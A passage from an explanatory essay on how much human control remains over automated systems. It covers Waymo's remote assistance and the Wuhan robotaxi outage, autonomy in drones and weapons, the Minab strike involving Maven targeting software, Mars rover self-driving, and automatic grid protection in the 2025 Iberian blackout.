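| 3,000 | 3 | 9,000 | 75 |
| 4,000 | 3 | 12,000 | 100 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 | 167 |

These figures are minimums, because real requests come in bunches. They also assume that every assistant can answer every question, whereas Waymo certifies its staff for particular tasks and counts its emergency team among the 70. If confusing scenes raise the time per request from 30 seconds to 45, the 70 people can handle only 5,600 requests an hour, fewer than two per car.

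A problem in one city can also delay cars in others. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate of more than 1,200 Waymo cars in San Francisco. If a blackout made each of them request help eight times an hour, the assistants would receive more than 9,600 requests an hour from that city alone, and cars in Phoenix or Miami that shared the same assistants would have to wait too.

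However, the queue gets shorter when cars solve their own problems and no longer need an answer. Waymo also told Markey that requests grow more slowly than mileage because the software keeps improving. That helps on an ordinary day, but much less in a blackout, when hundreds of cars run into the same difficulty within minutes. The peaks in requests can therefore get worse even if the average number of requests per mile falls every year.

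### When stopping is the fallback

A car that can't continue its trip safely is supposed to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Aurora's trucks, for example, should pull safely off the freeway if no assistant responds to a request. Waymo's cars should look for a suitable place to pull over if they lose contact.

The remaining risk depends on where the car stops. Smith has spent years pressing for a "floor" in SAE International's standard, a minimum that a stop must meet to count as a minimal risk condition. In his view, if a car waiting for assistance pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not, its system arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4, because it has not reached safety unaided.

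The biggest known failure of this fallback happened in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. At least 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped on the city's roads, according to a traffic officer whom Reuters cites in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). They did not pull over, and some stopped in the middle lane of a ring road with traffic passing on both sides, as The Next Web describes in *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). The emergency button unlocked the doors, but many passengers thought it too dangerous to get out, and some sat in their cars for up to two hours, Financial News (2026) reports. Police reported no injuries, although other vehicles rear-ended several of the robotaxis.

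Police blamed a "system failure". The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered their "minimum risk" strategy of stopping where they were. Baidu had still not published the cause when FintecDaily ran *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) in September.

If the lost connection was the cause, each car did roughly what its designers intended, and together they blocked the city's main roads. This was a common-mode failure, in which many machines fail at once because they share software, data or a supplier. One car that stops with its hazard lights on may well be safer than one that drives on without contact. The balance changes when a hundred cars stop at once, but each car's fallback doesn't take the others into account. The lost connection would also have cut off the operator's remote tools when it needed them,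 leaving the rescue to police and staff on the ground.

China's draft mandatory standard for automated driving addresses this weakness. According to 凤凰网, it requires the onboard system to find a reasonable course of action by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The failures differed, since San Francisco had too few people to answer and the cars in Wuhan apparently couldn't reach anyone, but the Chinese draft and Waymo's update both move towards letting the car decide more.

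A fallback that relies on stopping can also fail if the car has to wait too long. After the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge in July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in the gridlock, and crews had to tow several that ran out of charge. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that people got out of their own cars to yell at the empty vehicles. A human driver in the same jam might have backed up when asked.

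### What the operator can change

Waymo's assistants can't steer a car, but the company can take every car in a city off the road. On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet, but one car still blocked traffic at a flooded junction and another was disabled elsewhere before the company suspended its Bay Area service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. The following week, with more storms and unusually high tides forecast, it acted earlier and stopped the service from 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, according to ABC News's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

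The second pause shows a fleet-wide stop at its most effective. Such a stop can keep cars out of a flood but can't free a car already standing in one, so people have to anticipate the trouble. This kind of control is slower and more ordinary than overruling a machine in the middle of a manoeuvre.

The operator can also change where the cars may go. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. That same day Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, as ABC News reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The company could withdraw thousands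 of cars from freeways within a day, without sending anyone to the cars.

Software updates, such as the one after the blackout, can spread a mistake to every car in the fleet, whereas an assistant's mistake usually affects one car.

But sending an update is easier than making sure it works. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) notes that Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 because they had illegally passed school buses in Texas at least 19 times since the start of the school year. The recall was a software update, so the cars didn't have to go back to a garage. The incident in which the assistant wrongly answered "No" happened the following month. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman concludes that the recall "failed to fully address the issue".

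Waymo's effective control was therefore incomplete in the school bus case. It noticed the problem and changed the software, but its cars kept passing buses. Nothing suggests that the cars had an aim of their own. The engineers couldn't be sure that their fix covered every situation in which a car might meet a bus, which is hard to guarantee with trained software.

If the corrections fail, people can still do without the cars. Wuhan had no Apollo Go service for about four months, and when it resumed in August it covered only some outlying districts. China suspended new robotaxi permits after the failure and allowed them again in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). The Bay Area, too, could go into Thanksgiving week without Waymo. Neither place has an entrenched dependence on robotaxis yet, because buses, trains and human drivers can take most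 of the passengers. Smith and his fellow legal scholar Matt Wansley want emergency plans to cover "mass dependence" on automated vehicles, among other things, as well as overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews.

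## How much do drones and planetary robots decide on their own?

A robotaxi that loses contact with its operator can stop where it is. This can block a ring road, as it did in Wuhan, but usually doesn't harm the passengers. An attack drone that hovers when its radio link fails will run out of battery or get shot down. A Mars rover can stop safely, but messages take so long to arrive that it would spend most of its working life waiting for instructions. Drones and rovers need some independence because people can't reach them when a decision is needed, mainly due to jamming for drones and distance for rovers.

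### What jamming does to a drone

Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine are "first-person view" drones. The pilot wears goggles that show the video from the drone's camera and steers by radio. A jammer drowns out the pilot's signal by transmitting noise on the same frequency.

In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so a jammer gets more effective as the drone approaches it. Suppose a pilot is 10 km from a tank that carries a jammer, and the two transmitters are equally powerful. When the drone is 1 km from the tank, the pilot is 9 km behind it, and the jammer's noise is 9² = 81 times as strong as the pilot's signal. At 100 metres it is about 9,800 times as strong. Hills and buildings add to the problem by blocking the pilot's line of sight as the drone descends towards its target.

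The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last few hundred metres, and engineers have had most success automating that part of the flight. The pilot finds a target on the video and marks it. A small computer on the drone then searches each new frame for the same pattern and steers to keep it centred, so the drone carries on towards the target even if the link drops.

In a March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Going from 15% to 75% would cut the average number of drones needed per hit from about 6.7 to 1.3, which explains the demand. But the percentages don't come from a controlled trial, and the developers and military units who know the hit rates have an interest in reporting high ones. In July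 2025 the drone software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits, which is evidence of demand but not of how well the kits work in combat.

Both armies also get around jamming without autonomy. They fly drones that unspool a fibre-optic cable behind them, so the pilot can steer all the way to the target.

### Which decisions software makes in combat

Before the final approach, a drone has to find its way to the target area. Jammers block satellite positioning too, so some drones compare the ground below with stored images or estimate their position from their own movements. When Ukraine attacked Russian airbases in June 2025 with drones hidden in lorries, its security service said that some of the drones had lost their signal, switched to software and followed a planned route. Videos confirm the attack, but the claim about the software comes from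 the service that ran the operation.

Recognising a target is harder than following one. Software can detect a tank in an open field, but soldiers hide their tanks. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone developer Aero Center, says that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because of camouflage. A drone developer has little reason to understate what the technology can do, so this estimate deserves more weight than a figure from a sales pitch. Aero Center and every other Ukrainian drone company that Livingstone's outlet spoke to leave the final strike to a person, because they consider the risk of hitting the wrong thing too high. This is how the companies want their products used, but a military unit at the front could use them differently.

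| Stage | What software does in combat now | What people usually still do |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Holds a course without satellite signals | Choose the route or the area |
| Target recognition | Marks likely vehicles or soldiers on the video | Confirm the target and find hidden ones |
| Final approach | Follows a marked target and steers into it | Mark the target |
| Decision to strike | Makes it in a few kinds of weapon, within preset limits | Make it in most attacks |

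The exceptions in the last row predate the war in Ukraine. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives on enemy radars it detects, without anyone approving the individual target. This works because a radar emits a distinctive signal and is almost always military. A person or a lorry is much harder to classify.

Claims that drones now choose such targets by themselves are difficult to check. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets on its own. Investigators who find a powerful processor and recognition software in a wrecked drone learn what it might have done, but they can seldom tell whether a pilot had already marked the target. Similarly, a United Nations panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had been used in Libya and could attack without a data connection, but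 it did not establish whether they had chosen targets by themselves there.

### Swarms

A group of drones is a swarm only if the drones exchange messages and divide the work among themselves, which lets one person direct several of them. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian units had used software from a company called Swarmer in more than a hundred combat missions. A typical group had three drones, one to observe and two to drop small bombs, and the largest had eight. People chose the target area and gave permission to attack. The drones then worked out the route, which of them should drop its bombs, and when.

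This is real combat use, but on a far smaller scale than the thousands of drones in some forecasts. People decide to attack, while software decides when and which drones carry it out, a division the table can't show. An army short of pilots probably values the saving in labour most. Like the remote assistants for robotaxis, each person also has more machines to watch, but with much less time to respond.

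### Directive 3000.09 and the talks in Geneva

The best-known national policy on these weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

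The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What is appropriate depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and the directive does not require a human to approve every strike. Senior officials must review autonomous weapons before development and again before they go into service. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised defences that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship, because nobody could approve each shot in time. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

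By these definitions, a drone that follows a target its pilot has marked is semi-autonomous, and the Harpy is autonomous. Swarmer's groups are harder to classify, because it's debatable whether "everything in that trench" is a specific group of targets that an operator has selected.

Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for over a decade, under a United Nations convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. Their draft text would prohibit autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest, requiring human judgement and control suited to the context. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In late 2025 more than 150 states backed a General Assembly resolution on the subject, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The group's mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November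 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of that year, but no treaty on autonomous weapons is in force.

The strictest rules in both the directive and the draft text apply only to weapons that can select and attack a target without a person. They therefore don't cover software that only recommends targets to people, however many it recommends.

### The Minab school strike

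On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, southern Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are as high as 175.

The American military was using the Maven Smart System, targeting software built by Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. Maven combines data from drones, satellites, radar and other sources (179 of them at US Central Command in 2024) on one map. Image-recognition models label possible targets, and people are supposed to check the labels. A user can then select a target, compare the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the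 same screen. Language models (Anthropic's Claude at the time) help users search and summarise material.

With Maven, nothing happens until a person acts. It is at around level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation, where the computer suggests an option that the person may ignore. That is far less autonomy than a robotaxi has when it changes lanes.

The error began years before the war. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and American records still listed it as a military site. Erfan's (2026) *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged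 them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, likewise names the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two main failures investigators found.

According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said that Maven then included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. According to Erfan, cuts had reduced their team at Central Command from ten people to one.

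The pace matters because checking takes labour. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. If, for illustration, a thorough check of one target takes four hours, 1,000 checks take 4,000 hours, or about 333 people each working a twelve-hour shift. If each check takes five minutes, seven people can do it. The military could have spread thorough checks of fixed sites over the months before the war, but evidently nobody properly checked the school in Minab.

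CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That may be true if an army spends the saved time on checking, but it is much less plausible when commanders use that time to attack more targets and the staff who would have done the checking are gone.

#### How much of this was Maven's fault?

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives the opposite account. Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, said the compound would have been a "deliberate" target, from a list that the United States had compiled over decades and military lawyers had reviewed. AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. In this account, human analysts missed changes in satellite images and publicly available information about the school, and AI would probably have caught the mistake.

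The two accounts agree that the records were outdated but differ on whether the software mattered. Albergotti wrote in March, less than three weeks after the strike, and relied partly on how such targets normally get onto the list. Bloomberg's sources were involved in the internal review and spoke later, so their account is probably closer to what happened. But they don't rule out that planners would have attacked the site from the old list without Maven. The United States made comparable mistakes before it had AI. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people.

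Accounts also differ on whether staff were warned. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relates that, according to three sources who spoke to CNN, commanders ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts. According to Erfan, some staff expected Maven to flag the inconsistent intelligence on Minab, and it didn't. The two accounts may describe different systems, or the warnings may have been about old data in general, with no flag on this particular site. If people saw a warning and overrode it, they could have prevented the strike but chose speed, whereas if they relied on a check that Maven wasn't performing, they approved the target without knowing that nobody had checked it.

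Palantir denies that its software was at fault. It told Bloomberg, in a statement Erfan quotes, that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence against its software. The denial is compatible with the charge of over-reliance, because people can rely on a program for something its makers never promised. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This suggests that such a check was feasible, though it isn't an admission of fault.

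The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its findings, but O'Connor reports that it had not done so by 26 November 2026. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say that an outside general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections, which took place on 3 November. Headlines about what "Pentagon investigators found" are therefore based on anonymous accounts of an unpublished review.

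#### What the approval was worth

David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, and Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. A Palantir executive quoted in Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* also says that "there is always a human that makes the ultimate decision". Even if a person did decide, the school was still hit. Requiring approval stops a machine from attacking when nobody responds, but it does little to prevent errors from a wrong recommendation if the person approving it sees only the same outdated record. In the case of the Waymo car and the school bus in Austin, by contrast, the person gave the wrong answer.

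Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window for reviewing targets, which makes meaningful human control harder to ensure. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, thinks whether somebody checks the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. He said false assumptions that nobody challenged caused many civilian deaths before AI, and AI that copies existing procedures can make the same error faster.

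People kept authority over Maven throughout, and it had no aim of its own. They failed at the first part of effective control, which is noticing the problem. One analyst noticed it seven years beforehand, but the correction never reached the people who chose the targets. Commanders, not the software, set the pace when they chose to hit a thousand targets in a day.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). More software could well help, provided it draws on something other than the old database, such as recent satellite images. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Livingstone, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility.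 These figures are a reason for caution, although the models have probably improved a great deal since then.

### Why nobody can steer a Mars rover by hand

On Mars, the obstacle to remote control is signal delay rather than enemy jamming. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, *c*, about 300,000 km per second, so a message takes *d*/*c* seconds to travel a distance *d*. A driver on Earth sees a rock in the rover's path *d*/*c* seconds after the rover takes the picture, and the order to stop takes just as long to arrive. A rover moving at speed *v* therefore travels 2*dv*/*c* between taking the picture and receiving the order. NASA's Perseverance, which landed in 2021, has a top speed of about 4.2 cm per second.

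| Where the rover is | Distance from Earth | One-way delay | Round trip | Distance covered before it can obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 11 cm |
| Mars, near its closest | 55 million km | 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 15 m |
| Mars, on average | 225 million km | 12.5 minutes | 25 minutes | 63 m |
| Mars, near its farthest | 400 million km | 22 minutes | 44 minutes | 112 m |

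Steering a rover on the Moon from Earth is awkward but possible, and Soviet crews did it with two Lunokhod rovers in the early 1970s. On Mars, even a slow rover could drive off a ledge long before an order to brake arrived from Earth.

Engineers usually send the rover one plan for a whole Martian day or more, which it has to carry out alone. If they had it move a metre, send a picture and wait for instructions, each metre would take at least 25 minutes at the average distance between Earth and Mars. The rover would also need a continuous connection, but it sends most of its data through orbiters that pass overhead a few times a day, and the antennas on Earth serve many other spacecraft.

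### How a rover chooses a path and a rock

A typical plan specifies where the rover drives, what it photographs and which instruments it uses. People choose the destination and often some points along the way. Between those points, Perseverance can use its self-driving software, AutoNav.

The rover's cameras take two pictures from slightly different positions, and the software uses the differences to build a three-dimensional map of the ground ahead. It lays many possible paths over the map and ranks them by a rough estimate of time and difficulty. Then it checks the top-ranked path more carefully, calculating how the wheels would sit on the ground, how far the rover would tilt and whether a rock could touch its underside. If the path fails, the software checks the next one. The rover drives a short way along the first path that passes, then takes new pictures and repeats the process.

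If no path passes its checks, the rover stops and waits for instructions from people. Stopping is safer for a rover than for a car on a city street because the rover has no traffic behind it.

NASA engineers reported in 2023 that AutoNav had evaluated 88% of the 17.7 km that Perseverance drove in its first Martian year. The rover once drove nearly 700 metres without a person reviewing the route. It is very autonomous if judged by who makes the steering decisions.

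Rovers can also choose what to study, using criteria that scientists set. Since 2016 NASA's older rover Curiosity has used a program called AEGIS, which looks for rocks in a photograph by tracing their outlines, measures properties such as size and brightness, and ranks the rocks by the scientists' criteria. It then points a laser instrument at the best match. Over 2.5 km of new terrain, AEGIS picked the kind of material the scientists most wanted more than 93% of the time, whereas pointing without it would have been right about 24% of the time.

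### Levels of autonomy in space

European space engineers grade this kind of independence in a standard that the European Space Agency (ESA) shares with national agencies and industry. It has four levels for carrying out a mission:

- **E1:** people on the ground control the mission, and the spacecraft handles little more than its own safety.
- **E2:** the spacecraft carries out a schedule of commands that people prepared in advance.
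- **E3:** the spacecraft adapts its operations to events on board.
- **E4:** people send goals, and the spacecraft works out how to reach them and replans when necessary.

A single rover can operate at several levels on the same day. Taking a scheduled photograph at noon is E2. Driving to a chosen point with AutoNav is close to E4, but only for the driving. People on the ground set the goals even at E4, so the scale has no level for a spacecraft that picks its own mission.

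NASA tried something like E4 on an entire spacecraft as early as May 1999, when its Remote Agent software controlled Deep Space 1, a probe then roughly 100 million km from Earth. Engineers sent goals, such as taking pictures of asteroids for navigation. One program turned these goals into a timetable, a second carried it out, and a third diagnosed faults by comparing the spacecraft's readings with a model of how it should behave.

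On the second day, the software failed to switch off the engine when it should have. Engineers noticed, halted the experiment and traced the problem to a rare coincidence of timing that had left part of the program waiting for a signal that would never come. Extensive testing had missed it. Three days later the engineers ran a shorter test with simulated faults, including a stuck thruster valve, and the Remote Agent dealt with them and met the remaining objectives. The engineers could take back control because the probe was in empty space with nothing to hit, which gave them hours to work out what was wrong.

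### A language model plans a drive

In January 2026 NASA announced that Perseverance had completed the first drives on Mars planned by generative AI, covering 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December. According to NASA, the language model worked on Earth, at the planning stage, and did not drive the rover.

Engineers at the agency's Jet Propulsion Laboratory gave the same kind of orbital images and slope data that human planners use to a version of Claude that can interpret images. The model identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and plotted a path as a series of waypoints. Before sending anything to Mars, the engineers ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. According to Anthropic, they also made small changes, partly because ground-level images showed ripples the model had not seen. Perseverance's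 own software still handled the driving between waypoints.

The model took over part of a human planner's job, and people checked the result before it could do any harm. They had time because a day's plan covers only a few hundred metres. A targeting cell that approves a thousand strikes in a day could also check every target against a second source, but it would need many more people or have to approve strikes more slowly.

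### Autonomy without reach

Perseverance makes more decisions without people than Maven does. It steers around rocks for hours while nobody can intervene, whereas Maven can't launch a missile until someone orders it. Yet few people worry about a rover taking over, because hardly anything beyond the rover depends on its decisions. If it drives into soft sand, as NASA's rover Spirit did in 2009, scientists may lose an expensive machine, but no city loses power and no other vehicle gets the same faulty order.

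People can't overrule a rover in time, since they learn of a bad turn 12 minutes after it happens. They accepted this in advance, for one vehicle in an empty place. Ending the rover's role is also easy, because it finishes its last plan and waits if the team stops sending new ones. People can't stop a drone this way once it has locked onto its target, though its flight lasts only minutes. The electricity grid offers much better examples of machines that people can neither interrupt quickly nor do without.

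## How far do machines already run the electricity grid?

Wires store almost no energy, so power plants have to produce as much electricity as customers use at every moment. A large mismatch can black out a country within seconds. Engineers have therefore given the fastest decisions to machines and kept most of the slower ones for people.

| Layer | Time to act | What machines do | How they work | What people can change |
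|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | Milliseconds | Disconnect faulty or endangered equipment | Fixed rules | Settings beforehand, reconnection afterwards |
| Frequency control | Seconds | Adjust power plants and batteries; cut off customers in an emergency | Fixed rules | Targets, reserves and settings |
| Dispatch | Minutes | Work out how much each plant should produce | Mathematical optimisation, often using learned forecasts | Orders to particular plants, exports, the choice of lines in use |
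| Planning | Days to years | Forecast demand and simulate future grids | Physical simulation and, increasingly, learned models | Almost everything |

### Relays

Suppose a tree falls onto a 400 kV line and causes a short circuit. A relay at the end of the line continually divides the voltage by the current. In normal use the result might be 230 ohms, but a short circuit 50 km away brings it down to about 15. The relay opens the circuit breaker if the result drops below, say, 24 ohms, and the line is dead in about a tenth of a second.

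Operators learn of the disconnection from an alarm. They can switch the line back on, and engineers can change the threshold for next time, but nobody has time to object before it happens. The relay has very little autonomy, since it only compares two numbers, yet at that moment it has full authority over a breaker that can cut power to a town. A microwave oven that shuts off when someone opens the door works on the same principle.

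### Two seconds to 49 hertz

Most conventional power plants drive heavy spinning generators. In continental Europe these all turn in step and produce a current that alternates 50 times a second, or at 50 hertz (Hz). When a plant fails, the other generators at first make up the shortfall from the energy of their own rotation. This slows them down, so the frequency falls. The initial rate of fall is

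*f*₀ × Δ*P* / (2*H*)

where *f*₀ is the normal frequency, Δ*P* is the share of supply lost, and *H* is the stored rotational energy, measured in seconds. An *H* of 5 seconds means that the spinning machines hold enough energy to supply the whole grid for five seconds.

If a 50 Hz grid with an *H* of 5 seconds loses 10% of its supply, the frequency falls by 50 × 0.1 / (2 × 5) = 0.5 Hz a second. The grid's spinning machines store 5 seconds' supply, and the shortfall uses up a tenth of a second's supply every second, or 2% of the stored energy. Rotational energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so losing 2% of it slows the machines by about 1%, which is 0.5 Hz.

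If nothing responds, the frequency reaches 49 Hz in about two seconds, and grids in continental Europe start cutting off customers automatically. With half the stored rotational energy, it takes only one second. This matters more as grids replace conventional plants with wind and solar plants, which connect through electronics and usually add little or no rotational energy.

Governors adjust a power plant's output automatically, because no operator could read an alarm, choose a spare plant and phone it in two seconds. James Watt fitted governors to steam engines in 1788, using a pair of spinning balls that closed the steam valve when the engine ran too fast. A modern governor is a control loop like the thermostat, with 50 Hz as its target. At a common setting, it raises a plant's output by 20% of capacity for every 0.5 Hz that the frequency drops, if the plant has that much to spare. Batteries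 can respond within a fraction of a second. A central computer then sends new targets to selected plants every few seconds until the frequency recovers.

People choose the settings and the amount of spare capacity in advance. Engineers automated this layer long before modern AI, and it still runs on fixed rules. It is already an extreme case of dependence, if the test is whether people can withdraw the machines without unbearable consequences, because no number of extra staff could do the work. Few people find that alarming, since the rules are narrow and engineers know them.

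### Dispatch

At the next layer, people can still intervene. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, runs a program every five minutes that works out the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading any line. People wrote the equations it solves, and ERCOT's operators can depart from its solution. On the morning of 28 January 2026, when supplies were tight, they gave thermal power plants extra orders to run and spoken dispatch instructions, according to ERCOT's *System Operations Update* (2026). ERCOT is also developing a tool for instructing large electricity users to cut their consumption, which may soon make some of this work easier for operators.

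Planning leaves engineers even more time. If a simulation suggests that a new factory would overload a line, they can question the result, rerun the simulation or build another line.

These arrangements work only if each response is fast enough for the problem it addresses. In Spain in 2025, people still manually switched some of the equipment that controls voltage.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators investigated, led by two engineers from countries the blackout had not affected. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the blackout as the first in Europe driven by excessive voltage, though the panel found no single cause.

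Operators manage voltage largely through reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between the lines and connected equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines raise it by producing reactive power.

In the half hour before the collapse, power flows on the European grid twice began to oscillate. Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain, according to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, POWER Magazine's summary of the 472-page report. These steps also reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage. Operators had meanwhile disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had been too low during the oscillations. By 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected.

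| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points, while large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects in several regions |
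| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | Protection devices cut the alternating-current lines to France |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France stops and the Iberian system collapses |

Each plant that disconnected also stopped absorbing reactive power. That pushed up the voltage for the plants still running, so more of them disconnected. The peninsula's grid began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe's only 22 seconds after the failure near Granada.

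#### What the automatic equipment did

Most of the machines followed their settings, but many of the settings suited the individual plant better than the grid. Spain's renewable plants generally absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. If a solar plant producing 100 MW absorbs 20 units of reactive power, it absorbs only 10 when its output falls to 50 MW, even if the voltage is rising and the grid needs it to absorb more. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the electricity industry, noted that Spain had for many years required plants to be able to control voltage but hadn't used that ability.

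The panel also found that some plants disconnected at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, and some did so instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Disconnecting protects a solar plant's equipment from dangerously high voltage, but the trouble came from the same safeguard activating in many machines at once, as with the stalled robotaxis in Wuhan.

The last line of defence was automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers when the frequency falls too far. In its early account, ENTSO-E (2025) reported that the frequency reached 48.0 Hz and that the schemes in both countries activated. The panel later confirmed that they had worked as designed. However, they were designed for the usual emergency, a shortage of power, and they made this one worse. Customers' equipment also absorbs reactive power, so disconnecting it raised the voltage further, as Bialek (2026) pointed out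 in slides for a Cambridge seminar.

#### What the operators could do

The operators had dealt with the oscillations over several minutes. When the voltage rose, they still had reactors in reserve, but somebody had to choose which to connect and then switch them on, and there wasn't time. pv magazine reports that they also couldn't see in real time the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying.

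Grid incidents can unfold faster than even the official scale for classifying them allows for. The scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, but *Informe final sobre el apagón* (gruizlegal, 2026) reproduces the panel's observation that Spain's voltage stayed more than 10% above its nominal level for 16 seconds.

Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, published its own account nine months before the panel's. It stressed that its daily calculations assumed generators would meet their legal obligations, and it called for a dynamic voltage control service covering every type of plant (Red Eléctrica (2025)). The panel's findings partly support this defence, since several large conventional generators supplied the required reactive power less than 75% of the time. But Red Eléctrica also relied on manual switching, and Spain's rules let the voltage rise to 435 kV, which is above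 the harmonised European limit of 420 kV and almost at the level where plants could disconnect.

UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from a British energy research centre, rejects some commentators' claims that renewable energy or a lack of heavy spinning machines caused the blackout. The panel's simulations showed that more inertia would not have kept the peninsula synchronised with the rest of Europe, even though *H* in the frequency formula makes the lack of spinning machines a plausible explanation. How renewable plants controlled their voltage did matter, but that is a question of settings and rules. ENTSO-E's chair, Damian Cortinas, said in The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says* that nothing in the findings pointed to a cyber-attack.

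This was a clear but temporary loss of effective control. Crews restarted some power plants without outside power and drew electricity from France and Morocco. Several local restarts failed, but the Spanish and Portuguese transmission grids were running again by about 4 a.m. the next day.

One of the panel's remedies is to switch the reactors automatically. Waymo made a similar change after the San Francisco blackout by having its cars wait for fewer human confirmations. The case for automation is stronger in Spain, because the problem developed in seconds and more operators would hardly have helped. But the load shedding there was also automatic, so the new rules will have to cover emergencies that the old ones didn't.

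### What AI does in grids in 2026

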